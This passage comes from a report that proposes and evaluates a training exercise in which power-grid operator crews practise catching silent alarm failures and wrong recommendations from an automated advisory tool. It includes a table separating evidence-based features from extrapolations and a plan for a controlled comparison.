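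1. The instructor tells the crew how reliable the advisories are and which failures are possible. The crew then works an ordinary simulated shift, with phone calls and routine switching to compete for its attention. Most advisories are correct.
2. Contingency analysis stops updating, without any notice on the screen. A line then trips, and the loss of a second line would now overload a third. The contingency alarm that should warn of this stays silent. The crew could notice the old time stamp on the analysis, the open breakers or the increased flow on neighbouring lines.
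3. The instructor pauses the simulation and shows the crew when the alarm should have sounded and which displays revealed the problem. The crew then practises finding it.
4. Later, the advisory tool recommends a switching action to relieve congestion. It relies on a model that still lists a failed line as in service, so the action would overload another line. The crew can discover this by comparing the model with live breaker positions and repeating the power-flow calculation.
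5. The instructor again explains the error, whether or not the crew followed the recommendation, and lets the crew practise the check.
6. Several months later, during another training session, the crew meets one new silent failure and one new wrong recommendation after a long run of correct advisories. Nobody announces the test.

Some parts of this plan rest on experiments, while others are guesses about how far the results extend.

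| Feature | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A silent alarm | Students who had met misses in training were less likely to overlook the first one in the test | Supported for students on the same day |
| A wrong recommendation | Students who had met a wrong diagnosis checked later ones more thoroughly; the evidence that they made fewer errors is borderline | Supported for checking, tentative for errors |
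| Both failures in one exercise | Each kind of failure seemed to improve only the matching kind of checking | Reasonable inference; the combination is untested |
| Feedback after each failure | Students received feedback on the faults they had missed | Part of a successful package; its separate effect is unknown |
| An explanation of why the tool failed | Signallers who seldom intervened reported better understanding | Extrapolation |
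| Switching advice for a whole crew | The plant experiments tested individuals with fault diagnoses | Extrapolation |
| An effect that lasts for months | The longest delay tested was one week, with unclear results | Extrapolation |

To test whether the exercise works, a company would need a comparison group. Half of its crews could receive the same warning, explanations and practice with the displays, but face no failures until the retest. Instructors could then compare how many crews in each group noticed the silent failure and how many followed the wrong recommendation. They should also log which relevant displays each crew opened, since differences in checking are easier to detect than differences in rare errors.

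Scoring needs some care because crews may solve the same problem in different ways. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues, 2022), which also describes the same test of ACAT, adds up how far each piece of equipment is outside its operating limits. This measure would show how serious a crew's mistake was without requiring every crew to choose the same remedy. The retest should also include correct recommendations that look unusual, because a crew that has learned to distrust the tool too much may reject good advice.

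One company would probably have too few crews for a firm answer. Even if 80 per cent of crews trained without the failures overlooked the silent alarm at the retest, and only 40 per cent of those trained with them did, an experiment would need about 23 crews in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that large. Several grid companies would have to run the same exercise and pool their results.
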